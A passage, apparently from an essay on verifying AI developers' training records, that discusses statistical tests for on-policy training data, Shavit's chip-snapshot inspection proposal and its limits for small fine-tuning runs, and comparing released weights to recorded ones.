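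$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \Big[ -\log \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - H_t \Big],$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the checkpoint's next-token probabilities, meaning the average value of $-\log \pi_i$ when the checkpoint chooses the token itself. If the checkpoint wrote the text by ordinary sampling, $g$ should be close to zero. Text from a teacher will usually push it above or below.

For example, suppose the checkpoint gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80. If a teacher chooses evenly between the first two, the average negative log-probability of its tokens under the checkpoint is 0.98, which makes $g$ about 0.18. If every position looked like this, the result over 1,000 tokens would be about eight standard errors from zero. The inspector would have to use the same sampling settings as the developer and allow for rollouts from slightly older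 weights.

Passing this check shows that the data were on-policy, which is true of both direct RL and on-policy distillation. To tell the two apart, the inspector can repeat a few training steps from the stored rollouts, once using the recorded scores and once using the teacher's probabilities, and see which version reproduces the next checkpoint. Some recipes use both in the same step, which should match neither version exactly. This test is a proposal based on how the two methods compute their updates, and small numerical differences between computers could make the result unclear.

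All three papers on training records date from 2023, before the first reasoning models appeared. In ordinary pretraining, the data exist before the run starts, so the developer can commit to them in advance. In RL, the model generates its data during the run, so the record has to include the prompts, the scoring program and, for agent tasks, every response from the environment. If a web search would return a different result today than it did in March, the inspector can replay the stored result but can't generate the same rollout again.

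Developers have also been reluctant to provide such records. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) found that developers tended to make general and unverifiable claims about their data, especially the data for fine-tuning and RL. The records would reveal trade secrets, so both Shavit and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* look for ways to check them without giving the inspector everything. Shavit compares the process to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt.

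Even a genuine transcript covers only the runs that a developer admits to. To uncover the others, Shavit proposes having AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors can sample chips and demand a transcript for each snapshot they find. He estimates that for an owner of 100,000 chips, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about $10^{25}$ operations within a month of its end. That run would take 115,000 chip-days on Nvidia's H100.

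Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would take only about 23 chip-days at the same speed. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, that would leave about two snapshots, and inspectors would have to check nearly every chip to have a good chance of finding one. Many RL runs are also small by this standard. The Qwen run described earlier took 17,920 GPU hours, or about 750 chip-days. Shavit says that his framework doesn't apply to small-scale training, including fine-tuning existing large models, and that people can copy finished weights undetectably.

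The released checkpoint can close part of this gap. If a developer's transcript runs up to the release, its final weights should be identical to the released ones. Any difference means the weights changed after the record stopped, and the inspector can establish this without knowing whether the cause was RL, distillation or a harmless change such as conversion to another number format. The developer can then explain the difference, and the inspector can test that explanation on a much smaller update than the one separating the released model from its base.
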